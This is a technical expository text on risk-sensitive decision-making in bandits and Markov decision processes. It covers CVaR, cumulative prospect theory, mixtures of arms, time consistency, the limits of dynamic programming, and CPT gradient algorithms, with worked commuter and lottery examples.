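Over a short run, the best plan can depend on what has happened so far. With two rounds and a tail share below one half, CVaR is the worse of the two results. Suppose one route is always 7 minutes late, and another is on time on 75% of mornings, 8 minutes late on 20% and 40 minutes late on 5%. Over two mornings, a commuter's longer delay is 7 minutes if she takes the steady route twice and averages 6.62 minutes if she takes the variable route twice. The average falls to 6.30 minutes if she starts with the variable route and switches only if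 it makes her 8 minutes late. After an 8-minute delay, the steady route can't increase her longer delay, while the variable route could raise it to 40 minutes.

This advantage fades in long runs. Cassel and colleagues proved that if the score is continuous over mixtures of the arms, and each arm's observed distribution converges to its true one, an agent can do as well in the long run by choosing arms at random in fixed proportions. If the score is also quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two distributions never scores higher than the better of the two, the agent can do as well by always choosing a single arm. Negative variance is quasiconvex, as the two roads illustrate, and so are mean-variance, entropic risk and CVaR when they penalise risk.

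Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi assume in their later, longer paper, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, that no mixture of arms beats the best single arm. They concede that this may lose some generality, but say they "could not find any interesting performance measure that violates this inequality".

Under that assumption, a UCB algorithm works much as before, with the new score in place of the average. Regret in this section is per round. Over T rounds, it shrinks like log T / T (a total of log T) if the score is smooth enough, and roughly like 1/√T otherwise. Mean-variance and entropic risk get the faster rate for bounded rewards. CVaR gets it only if outcomes near the edge of the tail are common enough, which is not true of routes A and B as described here. Cassel and colleagues measure regret by the whole-run score because the per-arm score can underestimate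 it. If the commuter splits her mornings evenly between A and B, the whole-run score puts her CVaR 14 minutes worse than always taking A, and the per-arm score puts it 13 minutes worse.

### Preference metrics that favour a mixture

Tatlı and colleagues found scores that break the assumption. Their preference metrics generalise the distortion risk measures. For a reward X that is never negative, the metric is

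U_h(X) = ∫₀^∞ h(P(X > x)) dx,

where h(0) = 0. The function h doesn't have to increase or reach 1 at the end. If h(1) = 0, every certain reward scores 0 however large it is, and the metric measures spread.

Their main example is the Gini deviation, with h(u) = u(1 − u), which equals half the average difference between two independent draws. A coin that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise scores p(1 − p), so coins with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 each score 0.09. An agent that plays each coin half the time receives a reward of 1 with overall probability 0.5, which scores 0.25. An algorithm that settles on either coin therefore loses 0.16 in every round relative to this mixture. Under the per-arm objective, the mixture would also score 0.09, so mixing would gain nothing.

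This metric rewards variability, and most people would not want an agent to maximise it on their behalf. A commuter who chose her routes this way would seek out the least predictable mix of delays. Tatlı and colleagues give two examples of people who might want variability. One is a trader who holds a straddle, a pair of options that pays more the further a price moves in either direction. But her profit is a reward, so she could just maximise her average profit. The other is a security patrol that tries to keep an adversary guessing. This is a better reason to spread choices out, but the metric ignores their order. A patrol that strictly alternated between two routes would score as well as one that tossed a coin each night, even though an adversary would soon notice the alternation.

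The shape of h determines whether a mixture can win. At any reward level x, a mixture's chance of exceeding x is the weighted average of the arms' chances. If h is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, then

h(Σ pᵢ · P(Xᵢ > x)) ≤ Σ pᵢ · h(P(Xᵢ > x)).

Adding this up over all x shows that, when h is convex, the mixture's score is at most the weighted average of the arms' scores, and so at most the score of the best arm. This applies to coherent distortion measures, because the concave function they use for delays becomes convex when we rewrite delays as negative rewards. A commuter who wants to minimise the CVaR of her delays over the year therefore has no reason to alternate between routes.

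If h is strictly concave, the inequality reverses. Tatlı and colleagues showed that for every such h, there is at least one set of arms where a mixture scores higher than any single arm. They proved this by constructing arms with different distributions but equal scores, so any mixture of them scores higher than each arm alone. For other sets, a single arm can still be best. With coins whose success rates are 0.1 and 0.4, for example, playing only the second gives the highest Gini deviation, because mixing in the first moves the pooled success rate further from 0.5.

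An earlier conference version, *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), linked mixtures to functions h that rise and then fall. This distinction is correct for coins that pay 0 or 1, because the score is then h of the pooled success rate, so if h always increases, the coin with the highest rate wins. With other rewards, an increasing h can favour a mixture too. For example, h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² gives the average of the better of two rewards drawn at random from the run. If one arm always pays 7.5 and another pays 10 or nothing with equal chances, both score 7.5, and an even mixture scores 8.1. This preference is much more natural than a taste for variance, since someone who sees two results and keeps the better one benefits from variety.

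Increasing concave functions give extra weight to good outcomes. For example, the version of CVaR in both papers applies h(u) = min(u/(1 − α), 1) to rewards, which averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. Tatlı and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is risk-seeking, so results for their "CVaR" don't apply to a cautious commuter.

### Inverse-S weighting

CPT's weighting functions are concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so neither theorem settles whether a mixture can win.

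Small examples suggest that spreading choices over arms can do better or worse than the best single arm. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $10 with a probability of 20% and another pays $40 with a probability of 2%. With the 1992 median parameters, the first ticket has a CPT value of 1.98 and the second 2.08. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $40, which has a value of 2.48. The mixture has a higher value because halving a small probability reduces its weight by much less than half. When the chance of $40 falls from 2% to 1%, its weight falls only from 8.1% to 5.5%.

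For rare losses, the same property makes mixing less attractive. Routes A and B have CPT values of −7.6 and −9.2, and an even mixture has a value of −9.0, well below A's. Taking B half the time instead of always halves the chance of a jam but cuts its weight only from 11.1% to 7.2%. A person with these parameters might therefore prefer to vary their long-shot bets but always take the same reliable route.

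A counterexample in the longer paper by Cassel and colleagues uses a crude version of the same shape. The score is the 10th percentile of the rewards plus the 90th, and half of it is a distortion measure whose function jumps near each end and is flat in the middle. One arm always gives a reward of 5. The other gives between 0 and 1 in 10% of rounds and between 5 and 50 in the rest. The variable arm alone scores 1 + 45 = 46. With a tiny share of the steady arm, fewer than 10% of all rewards are below 5, which raises the 10th percentile to 5 and the score to nearly 50. The score gets closer to 50 as that share shrinks but is only 46 at a share of zero, so no fixed proportion is best. An agent can still reach 50 in the long run by playing the steady arm only when rewards below 5 are about to make up 10% of all rewards. The jumps make this case artificial, and the smooth functions fitted to people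 would not produce it.

These gains exist only if the person evaluates the pooled rewards. If a machine picks one of the two lottery tickets at random and hands it over sealed, the buyer faces the mixture and may value it at 2.48. If she can read the ticket before the draw, she values it at about 2 each time. W-UCB's benchmark is the best single arm, which is sensible in the second case but may be too low in the first.

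### Learning the right proportions

An agent that may need to mix arms also has to estimate the best proportions and make its choices match them. The algorithms of Tatlı and colleagues take the empirical distribution of each arm, then search a grid of possible proportions, such as all multiples of 5%, for the mixture with the best score.

The simpler algorithm explores first and then commits. It plays every arm equally often for a fixed number of rounds, picks the best mixture on the grid, and uses the remaining rounds to bring each arm's share of all plays to its target. If exploration has already used an arm more than the target requires, the algorithm doesn't play it again. The length of the exploration phase depends on the gap between the best and second-best mixtures on the grid, which a learner normally doesn't know.

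The other algorithm is based on UCB and doesn't need the gap. After some forced exploration, it keeps a set of plausible distributions for each arm and chooses the mixture that would score best if the most favourable of them were true. It then plays the arm whose play count is furthest below its target. If the coins have success rates of 0.4 and 0.9, the ideal mixture plays the first coin 80% of the time, which gives a pooled success rate of 0.5. If the agent has played the first coin 70 times in 100 rounds, that coin is 10 plays short of its target, so the agent plays it next.

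If several mixtures tie for the best score, the agent must keep to one of them, because a blend of two can score worse than either. A route that is always 30 minutes late has the same CVaR for the worst 10% as route B, but a commuter who alternates between them gets a CVaR of 37.5 minutes. The algorithm therefore keeps its previous target while it remains among the best.

The guarantees are weaker when the best choice is a mixture than when it is a single arm. A coarse grid may miss the best proportions, while neighbouring mixtures on a fine grid are hard to tell apart. Consider the Gini deviation with two coins and a best mixture that uses both. Ignoring logarithms, the general bounds of Tatlı and colleagues shrink over T rounds like T^(−1/5) for the explore-then-commit algorithm and T^(−1/6) for the UCB version, so halving them takes 32 and 64 times as many rounds, respectively. The conference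 version of their paper has a faster rate for this metric, about T^(−1/3), because the score is nearly flat around its peak.

The constants are a bigger problem. For coins with success rates of 0.4 and 0.9 and a grid in steps of 10%, the formula for the exploration phase gives about 2.6 trillion rounds. But a few thousand tosses of each coin would be enough to get the pooled success rate within 0.01 of its best value, and an error of that size lowers the Gini deviation by only 0.0001. Nobody has yet proved a lower bound for problems in which a mixture is best, so it isn't clear how much the guarantees could improve.

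The explore-then-commit algorithm used a much shorter exploration phase than its formula required whenever the run was too short for the full one, so its experimental results don't test the guarantee. With two coins that land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.9, Tatlı and colleagues found that the UCB version had lower regret at every run length they tried, averaged over 1,000 trials. It also beat playing both coins equally often, but that is a weak comparison because equal play scores 0.2275, while the first coin alone scores 0.24 and the best mixture only 0.25. In another experiment, the UCB version's advantage over explore-then-commit grew as the number of arms rose from two to six.

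In the longer paper's more demanding test, which used three coins, the UCB version eventually scored higher than any single coin on the Gini deviation and on a second measure of spread. When the score was the plain average, the UCB version came close to the best coin without prior information that a single arm was best. The ranking of the two approaches was less consistent when rewards were normally distributed. Explore-then-commit had lower regret for the Gini deviation, and a faster variant of the UCB algorithm had lower regret for the average.

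Searching the grid also becomes slow as the number of arms grows. With six arms and steps of 1%, there are about 97 million mixtures. Tatlı and colleagues' third algorithm starts with a coarse grid and zooms in on the best region once the data clearly favour it. The user doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance but has to choose the final precision. In tests with two coins over 3 million rounds, a coarser final grid made the algorithm settle sooner but increased its regret. The guarantee covers only rewards of 0 or 1. For other rewards, the score can have several separate peaks as the proportions change, and an algorithm that zooms in early may pick the wrong one. Inverse-S weighting can produce such scores, but none of the regret experiments used it.

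## Why risk breaks step-by-step planning

The usual way to plan in an MDP is dynamic programming, the backward calculation behind the Bellman equation. At the closed bridge, the driver only had to compare waiting with turning back, and didn't need to know how likely the closure had been or how late she already was.

When she plans by the average, she can ignore any delay she has already suffered, because it adds the same amount to the average of every option. She can also ignore the mornings when the bridge is open, because they contribute a fixed amount to the overall average whatever she does when it is closed. As a result, the average for the whole journey equals the average, over the places she might reach next, of the averages from there onwards. This rule fails when a static objective, which applies a score once to the distribution of the whole return, uses CVaR or CPT as the score.

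### A plan that changes on arrival

Suppose that a game ends with nothing 75% of the time. Otherwise the player reaches a second stage, where she chooses between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. With the 1992 median parameters and a reference point of zero, her two options have these CPT values:

| When she judges | Sure 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 334 | 386 | gamble |
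| At the second stage | 1,148 | 898 | sure sum |

Before the game, she compares a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000 and plans to gamble on the 4,000. If she reaches the second stage, she takes the sure 3,000 instead, even though her plan already allowed for everything she has learned. These are the two choices of the common ratio effect, with the second-stage choice nested inside the one she faces before the game.

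The value of 3,000 is 78% of the value of 4,000, so she gambles only if the gamble's decision weight is more than 78% of the sure sum's. Before the game, the weights are 26.1% and 29.1%, a ratio of 90%, so she plans to gamble. At the second stage, they are 60.7% and 100%, so she takes the sure sum. The ratio falls because the weighting function is fairly flat between 20% and 25% but steep just below certainty. The same reversal occurs for any sure sum between about 2,270 and 3,530. Only a power function, w(p) = pᵏ, would rule out such reversals for every pair of single prizes, and no power function has the inverted-S shape. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) also attributes CPT's inconsistency to the distortion of probabilities.

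A score is time consistent if a plan that looks best at the start still looks best at its later steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a formal version for costs. If two plans have the same cost today, and one will score at least as well as the other tomorrow whatever happens, then it must also score at least as well today.

CVaR also fails this test. Suppose a driver who finds the bridge closed can wait, which makes her 60 minutes late, or try a detour, which makes her 30 minutes late 70% of the time and 120 minutes late otherwise, for an average of 57. When she plans at home, her worst 10% of mornings contain every closure plus an equal number of punctual trips. The CVaR is 30 minutes for waiting and 28.5 for the detour, so she plans to take the detour. At the bridge, the worst 10% of detours all make her 120 minutes late,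 so she waits.

A program can carry out the original plan. In the game, this is worth 386 by the player's initial standard, while replanning at the second stage is worth only 334. But a player who reaches the second stage and sees the agent gamble may well prefer to take the 3,000. Both rankings are hers, and CPT gives no reason to favour the earlier one, so the designer has to decide which one the agent should follow.

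### Which scores allow exact backward planning

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which scores dynamic programming can optimise exactly. They considered an idealised algorithm that starts at the last step and works backwards. For every state it keeps the complete distribution of the return from there onwards, and it picks the action whose distribution has the best score. The algorithm discards no information about the future, so if it fails for some score, no simpler backward method can succeed. For it to find the best policy in every MDP, the score needs two properties:

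- Independence, the condition from expected utility theory: mixing two distributions with the same third one never reverses their ranking.
- Translation: if one distribution scores at least as well as another, it still does after the same constant is added to every outcome of both.

Independence lets the agent ignore the branches it did not enter, and translation lets it ignore the reward it has already collected. For any violation of either property, the proof constructs a two-step MDP in which the backward algorithm picks the wrong action. For example, if mixing reverses a ranking, the agent in this MDP reaches the choice only some of the time, as in the game above.

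CVaR has the translation property but lacks independence, and CPT lacks both. The expected square of the total delay has independence but not the translation property. A driver who minimises it prefers a certain delay of 10 minutes (a penalty of 100) to an even chance of 15 minutes or none (an expected penalty of 112.5). If she is already 30 minutes late, the penalties become 1,600 and 1,462.5, so she prefers the gamble.

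The two properties together leave very few scores. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous score with independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function f. Translation then restricts f. Take an even chance of x or x + h, and let x + φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. Translation implies that φ(h) cannot depend on x, so

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.

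Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x). The ratio of f″ to f′ is therefore constant, which is true only of linear and exponential functions. So dynamic programming on the ordinary states can optimise only the average and entropic risk, or scores that rank policies the same way. The theorem covers continuous scores of an undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps. Value at risk falls outside the theorem because it isn't continuous, but this kind of dynamic programming can't optimise it either, because it lacks independence.

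Entropic risk works because an exponential turns sums into products. A delay of c minutes so far multiplies the expected penalty of every option by e^{θc}, which leaves their order unchanged. For costs, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/θ) · log E[e^{θV(s′)}] }.

With θ = 0.1, the driver at the closed bridge scores waiting at 60 and the detour at 108, so she waits. Given that choice, route B scores about 30.5 at home, the same score she gets by applying the measure to its whole distribution of delays. She would also have chosen to wait if she had planned at home.

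According to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), only the average and worst-case measures have the decomposition that dynamic programming needs. That seems right for coherent measures, but entropic risk, which isn't coherent, also decomposes. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) cites a result that, under mild conditions, the entropic family is the only time-consistent one among translation-invariant measures that depend only on the distribution.

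Discounting complicates the exponential case. A delay at step h counts for only γʰ of its length, so the agent should be less averse to risk about it. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the resulting Bellman equation, in which the risk parameter at step h is θγʰ. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, the parameter falls to 0.035 after ten steps. An optimal policy then depends on the time as well as the state, but it doesn't need to randomise. Keeping θ fixed would allow one rule to work at every step, but Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that for a risk-averse agent this gives a more pessimistic value than the static score, and that the worst-case gap grows with the number of steps.

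The equation also doesn't make learning easy. Santos and colleagues combine it with a tree search that simulates possible futures, and prove that the search converges to the optimal score. But the error bound for the bandit problem underlying the search includes the factor e^{2θR}, where R is the largest possible cost. For θ = 0.1 and delays of up to 60 minutes, this factor is about 163,000.

### Variance is hard even in a known environment

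The Bellman equation fails for the variance of the return, and there is strong evidence that no other method is fast in every case. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that deciding whether any policy achieves a given average return without exceeding a given variance is NP-hard, even when the agent knows every probability and reward. A method that solved every case of this problem quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

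The proof starts from the puzzle of whether a list of positive whole numbers can be made to sum to zero by giving each number a plus or minus sign. The list 3, 5, 8 can, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the list into an MDP. With probability one half, the run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses to gain or lose that amount. The return has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel, so an agent that can find a zero-variance policy can solve the puzzle. A list of 60 numbers has about 10¹⁸ possible sign patterns.

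The difficulty depends partly on the size of the rewards. When rewards are small whole numbers, exact and approximate algorithms run reasonably fast if the agent can see its accumulated reward, but the problem stays hard if it can see only the state and the time. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient general approach.

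The best policies for such an objective can also look perverse. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then chooses whether to collect a further 1. If the variance of the total must be zero, its best policy is to collect the second reward only when the first was 0, so that the total is always 1. This means turning down a free reward after a lucky start. Similarly, a fund manager whose clients judge her on the mean and variance of her annual return may try to lose money in the autumn after an unexpectedly good spring.

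### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

When only translation fails, the agent can add its accumulated reward to the state. For a driver who minimises the square of her total delay, "at the bridge, 30 minutes late" and "at the bridge, on time" are then different states. Each has its own best action, and the Bellman equation holds again.

The same device works for CVaR, even though CVaR lacks independence. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed this in 2011, starting from another formula for the measure:

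CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + (1/α) · E[max(Z − z, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold z, the expectation is an ordinary expected penalty on the total delay, so dynamic programming can minimise it if the state includes the delay so far. The agent repeats this for different thresholds and keeps the best one. For the driver with the detour, the best threshold is 0. Every minute of delay then counts equally, so at the closed bridge she should minimise her average delay by taking the detour. If she remembers this threshold, she will carry out the plan she made at home. The method finds the best plan from the starting point but doesn't make CVaR time consistent, because if she restarted the calculation at the bridge, she would choose a new threshold and wait.

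Tracking the running total adds a variable to the state, which makes the state space larger. On a journey with 20 stretches of road, each causing a delay of 0 to 60 minutes, rounded to the minute, there are 1,201 possible totals, and the agent may need a separate decision for every total at every junction. If it measures delays in seconds, there are 72,001 possible totals. With discounted or continuous rewards, the extra variable is continuous.

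A popular way to avoid this extra computation turned out to be wrong. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed tracking a tail share, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of the accumulated reward. Their method uses a formula that is correct for the CVaR of a fixed policy. The worst 10% of the driver's mornings include every closure, so a tail share of 10% at home becomes 100% at the closed bridge, where she should go by the average. But the right conversion depends on the policy, and the algorithm chooses the conversion and the policy together. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can miss the best policy however finely it divides the tail shares.

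For example, a driver might be 20 minutes late on half of all mornings whatever she does. On the other half, she can take a road that always makes her 30 minutes late or one that makes her 60 minutes late a quarter of the time and otherwise gets her there on time. At a tail share of 50%, both choices give a CVaR of 30 minutes, and so does any random mixture of them. The tail-share calculation wrongly gives 25 minutes. In effect, it lets an opponent divide the tail between the two kinds of morning and then lets the driver choose her road in response, when she actually has to choose her policy first.

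Hau and colleagues note that several later papers relied on the faulty method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. The approach does work for value at risk, and their result doesn't affect methods that track accumulated reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes a related obstacle. In its example, starting tail shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a share of 50% in the same later state, but each requires a different action there, so no policy that depends only on the state and the current tail share can be optimal for all three.

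### Keeping the whole distribution

Another approach, distributional dynamic programming, stores a distribution of future returns for each state instead of a single number. A state's distribution is a mixture of the distributions for its possible next states, each shifted by the reward for that transition. Once an agent has the distribution for a fixed policy, it can compute any score from it, including CVaR and CPT.

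The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice the agent approximates each distribution with a fixed number of points. Marthe and colleagues showed that with H steps, N points and rewards within a range Δ, the resulting error in CVaR at tail share α is at most H²Δ/(2αN). They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 points. For the 10% tail share, the bound is 24.5, which is large for a return between 0 and 70. The measured errors were several times smaller but grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted.

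This makes distributional methods useful for judging a policy, but the theorem of Marthe and colleagues still limits their use for choosing one, because it assumes an algorithm that keeps whole distributions. Marthe and colleagues also note that distributional methods can improve stability and exploration, which may explain why they work well in practice when the objective is the ordinary average.

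*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines distributional dynamic programming with accumulated reward, called stock. The combination can optimise CVaR, expected utilities and objectives that keep a quantity near a target. It can also optimise some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even with stock. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock.

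Adding the stock (the reward accumulated so far) to the state does not make step-by-step planning work for CPT with distorted probabilities. In the two-stage game, the agent has won nothing when it reaches the second stage, so the stock gives it no new information. Working backwards, it would still take the sure 3,000 and miss the plan worth 386. The best choice at the second stage depends on how likely the agent was to reach it and on what would have happened otherwise.

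### What the best CPT policies look like

Accumulated reward is still useful for CPT. Lepel and Barakat proved that an optimal policy needs to depend only on the state, the time and the accumulated reward, not on the rest of the history. For example, a commuter who cares about her total delay doesn't need to track the order of earlier jams. The proof starts with any policy that uses the full history and builds a new one that uses only these three quantities. For each combination of them, the new policy picks each action as often as the original does across all runs that reach that combination. At every step, both policies produce the same joint distribution of state and accumulated reward. They therefore produce the same distribution of final returns, and the same score under any objective that depends only on that distribution.

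The new policy may have to randomise, and this is sometimes essential. In an example from Lepel and Barakat, action A pays 1, and action B pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The value function is the identity, and the weighting function is

w(p) = 5p for p ≤ 0.1, and w(p) = 1/2 + (5/9)(p − 0.1) for larger p.

Always choosing A scores 1, and always choosing B scores 1.08. Choosing B with a probability of 20% scores 1.19, because the outcome 1.5 then has a 10% chance, which gets a weight of 50%. This weighting function is much more extreme than those fitted to people. With the 1992 weights for gains, always choosing A is best in this example. But randomising can also score higher under realistic weights, as in the previous section, where a mixture of two lottery tickets was worth more than either ticket.

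Remembering past rewards can help even when the utility function is exponential, although it would be unnecessary under expected utility. Lepel and Barakat keep the same weighting function and use the utility 1 − e^{−x/2}. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and scores 0.616. A policy that never gambles after a 0 and gambles 40% of the time after a 1 scores about 0.625. The gain is small, but it shows that no policy based on state and time alone is optimal.

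*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more familiar case. Someone finds a coupon for one of two bets. The safe bet has a 95% chance of paying €20. The risky bet has a 51% chance of winning €50 and a 44% chance of losing €5, and otherwise breaks even. The risky bet has the higher average, €23.30 against €19, but the safe bet has the higher CPT value. The paper reports that, with two coupons, the best choice under CPT is one bet of each kind.

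With the 1992 medians, the best plan that fixes both bets in advance is one safe bet and one risky bet. It scores 21.9, compared with 21.8 for two safe bets and 20.5 for two risky ones. Taking the risky bet first, and repeating it only after a win, does better still, with a score of 24.9. After a €50 win, a further loss of €5 only reduces a gain, so loss aversion no longer applies. To follow this plan, an agent must take its winnings into account.

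Brihaye and colleagues also describe the search exactly, in geometric terms. Each policy leads to some probability for every final outcome, and the achievable sets of probabilities form a many-sided solid. The best policy corresponds to the point of this solid with the highest CPT value. Their algorithm finds that point to any required precision for MDPs that give a reward only on reaching a final state. In such MDPs, an optimal policy needs no memory because no reward accumulates on the way, but it may need to randomise. CPT is neither convex nor concave, so its value can have several separate peaks over the solid, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Evaluating a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.

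### Nested objectives

The remaining repair changes the objective. A nested objective applies the score afresh at each step to the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of ρ( R(s, a) + γV(s′) ),

where ρ is CVaR, CPT or another score for rewards. This is a Bellman equation by construction, so the agent can plan backwards and will never want to abandon its plan. The formal condition for time consistency, together with some basic properties, in fact forces a score into this recursive form.

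Ramasubramanian and colleagues used this approach for CPT. They describe their objective as replacing the expectation at each step with the CPT value, but their printed recursion averages the values of the next states with undistorted probabilities. They prove that repeated updates converge if the weighting function has a bounded slope, a condition that excludes the 1992 function. Brihaye and colleagues note that convergence in other work on nested CPT also depends on restrictive assumptions.

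The main drawback of nesting is that the score no longer describes the distribution of the return. Suppose a traffic forecast warns of heavy traffic on 20% of mornings, and route B jams on a quarter of those mornings. The commuter cannot change her route after hearing the forecast. The chance of a jam is still 5%, and static CVaR for the worst 10% is still 30 minutes. With nesting, the CVaR after a warning is 60 minutes, because the chance of a jam is then 25%. The worst 10% of mornings all begin with a warning, so the nested score is also 60 minutes. If route A were always 40 minutes late, B would be the better route under the static score but the worse one under the nested score.

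With CPT, the same forecast makes the commuter less cautious. The weights for 20% and 25% chances of a loss are about 25.7% and 29.4%. Their product is 7.6%, compared with a weight of 11.1% for a single 5% chance. If the agent converts each intermediate value back into minutes, route B's score improves from −9.2 to −6.2. Route B now beats the original route A, which scores −7.6, so the recommendation changes because of a forecast that the commuter cannot use. *Distributional Deep Hedging* reports the same kind of effect in finance, where the value of a nested objective changes with how often a trader adjusts her position.

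Converting into minutes is a choice. Without this conversion, the agent applies the value function to a number that is already a subjective value. In the two-stage game, the sure 3,000 has a value of 1,148 at the second stage, and treating that value as money gives a value of 143 at the start instead of 334.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested risk measures as typically hard to interpret and static ones as easier. A nested measure may still suit someone who reassesses her situation at every step and minds each piece of bad news. But the 1992 experiments measured responses to single gambles, so they don't show that people apply the same weights repeatedly within one journey.

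Time consistency is also too weak a requirement to justify a particular nested score. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs one-step risk measures that make it time consistent. Very different policies can therefore be time consistent, so a designer who adopts a nested objective still needs evidence that its one-step scores match what the person wants.

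## Algorithms that optimise a human-aligned return

A CPT score for the whole return has no Bellman equation, so most algorithms that optimise it search over policies directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent repeatedly estimates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to θ raise the score fastest, and takes a small step in that direction.

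Suppose an app picks the commuter's road at random each morning without telling her, and its only parameter is the probability p of picking route B. With the 1992 medians, her score falls from −7.6 when the app nearly always picks A to about −9.5 at p = 0.85, then rises to −9.2 at p = 1. An algorithm that climbs this curve has to estimate its slope from sampled mornings.

### CPT-SPSA

Prashanth and colleagues adapted simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an established method for tuning a system through noisy simulations. Each iteration of their algorithm, CPT-SPSA, has four steps:

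1. Toss a coin for every parameter to get a list Δ of +1s and −1s.
2. Simulate m runs with the parameters θ + δΔ and another m with θ − δΔ, where δ is a small number.
3. Estimate the CPT value of each batch by sorting and weighting its returns. Call the results C⁺ and C⁻.
4. Add γ · (C⁺ − C⁻) / (2δΔᵢ) to each parameter θᵢ, where γ is the step size. If a parameter leaves its allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.

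For the app at p = 0.9 with δ = 0.05, the true scores are −9.37 at p = 0.95 and −9.47 at p = 0.85. The estimated slope is about 0.95, so the app raises p.

The method needs only two batches per iteration, however many parameters there are. Changing one parameter at a time would take 2,000 batches for a policy with 1,000 parameters. If gᵢ is the true slope for parameter i, then C⁺ − C⁻ is roughly 2δ times the sum of all the gⱼΔⱼ. Dividing by 2δΔᵢ leaves gᵢ plus terms from the other parameters. These terms have random signs and average to zero over many iterations, but they don't cancel in any single iteration, and the noise they add grows with the number of parameters.

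The batches must also grow during training, because the CPT estimator is biased. Random errors average out over many iterations, but a bias does not, and dividing by 2δ magnifies it. If the biases of C⁺ and C⁻ differ by 0.1, the estimated slope is off by 1 when δ is 0.05 and by 10 when δ is 0.005. Yet δ has to shrink for the estimate to approach the true slope. The convergence proof therefore requires

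1 / (m^(α/2) · δ) → 0,

where α is the Hölder exponent of the weighting function. In the paper's experiment, δ shrinks like n^(−0.101) over the iterations n. With α = 0.61, the batch size must then grow faster than n^0.33, which means about a sixfold increase over 200 iterations. (The paper's general example of suitable exponents prints this inequality backwards.)

If the score changes smoothly with θ and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, θ converges with probability 1 to the set of stationary points, where the slope is zero or points out of the allowed range. A stationary point may not be the best policy. Starting from p = 0.9, p rises to 1 and stays there with a score of −9.2, although nearly always picking A would score −7.6. Ordinary policy search can get stuck too, but in this example the average delay is linear in p, so it has no suboptimal local optimum.

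### The CPT policy gradient

SPSA treats a run as a black box, although the agent knows how likely it was to choose each of its own actions. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses this knowledge. After each run, it adjusts the probabilities of the actions taken in proportion to the run's return. Lepel and Barakat proved that the same method works for CPT if another number, φ, replaces the return:

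∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here J(θ) is the policy's CPT value, R is the return of a run, and π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of action aₜ after the history hₜ. The weight for a return of v is

φ(v) = ∫₀^{u⁺(v)} w⁺′(P(u⁺(R′) > z)) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(v)} w⁻′(P(u⁻(R′) > z)) dz,

where R′ is the return of another run under the same policy and w′ is the slope of w.

The formula comes from differentiating the CPT value. For gains, a small change in θ changes w⁺(P(u⁺(R) > z)) by the slope of w⁺ times the change in the probability. The gradient of that probability is the average of Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) over all runs, with runs whose gain is not above z counted as zero. A run with return v therefore contributes at every z below its gain u⁺(v), and integrating over these z gives the first integral. The same argument for losses gives the second. φ(v) measures how much the CPT value would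 change if runs with return v became slightly more common. If neither values nor probabilities are distorted, φ(v) = v and the algorithm is REINFORCE.

For the commuter, φ depends on how often each delay occurs under the app's current policy:

| Share of mornings on B | φ for 4 minutes late | φ for 60 minutes late | Average φ on B mornings | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10.0 | −261 | −13.1 | A |
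| 90% | −6.6 | −115 | −5.8 | B |

An hour's delay has a subjective value of −82.6 in both rows. If the app rarely picks B, jams occur on only 0.5% of all mornings. The weighting function is very steep at that probability, so each jam has a large effect on the update. If the app usually picks B, jams are more common and each has a smaller effect. This is why the curve has a peak at each end.

These probabilities are unknown, so the agent uses two batches of runs in each iteration. It sorts the n returns in one batch to estimate the return distribution, then computes φ for each of the m runs in the other batch and averages their contributions to the gradient.

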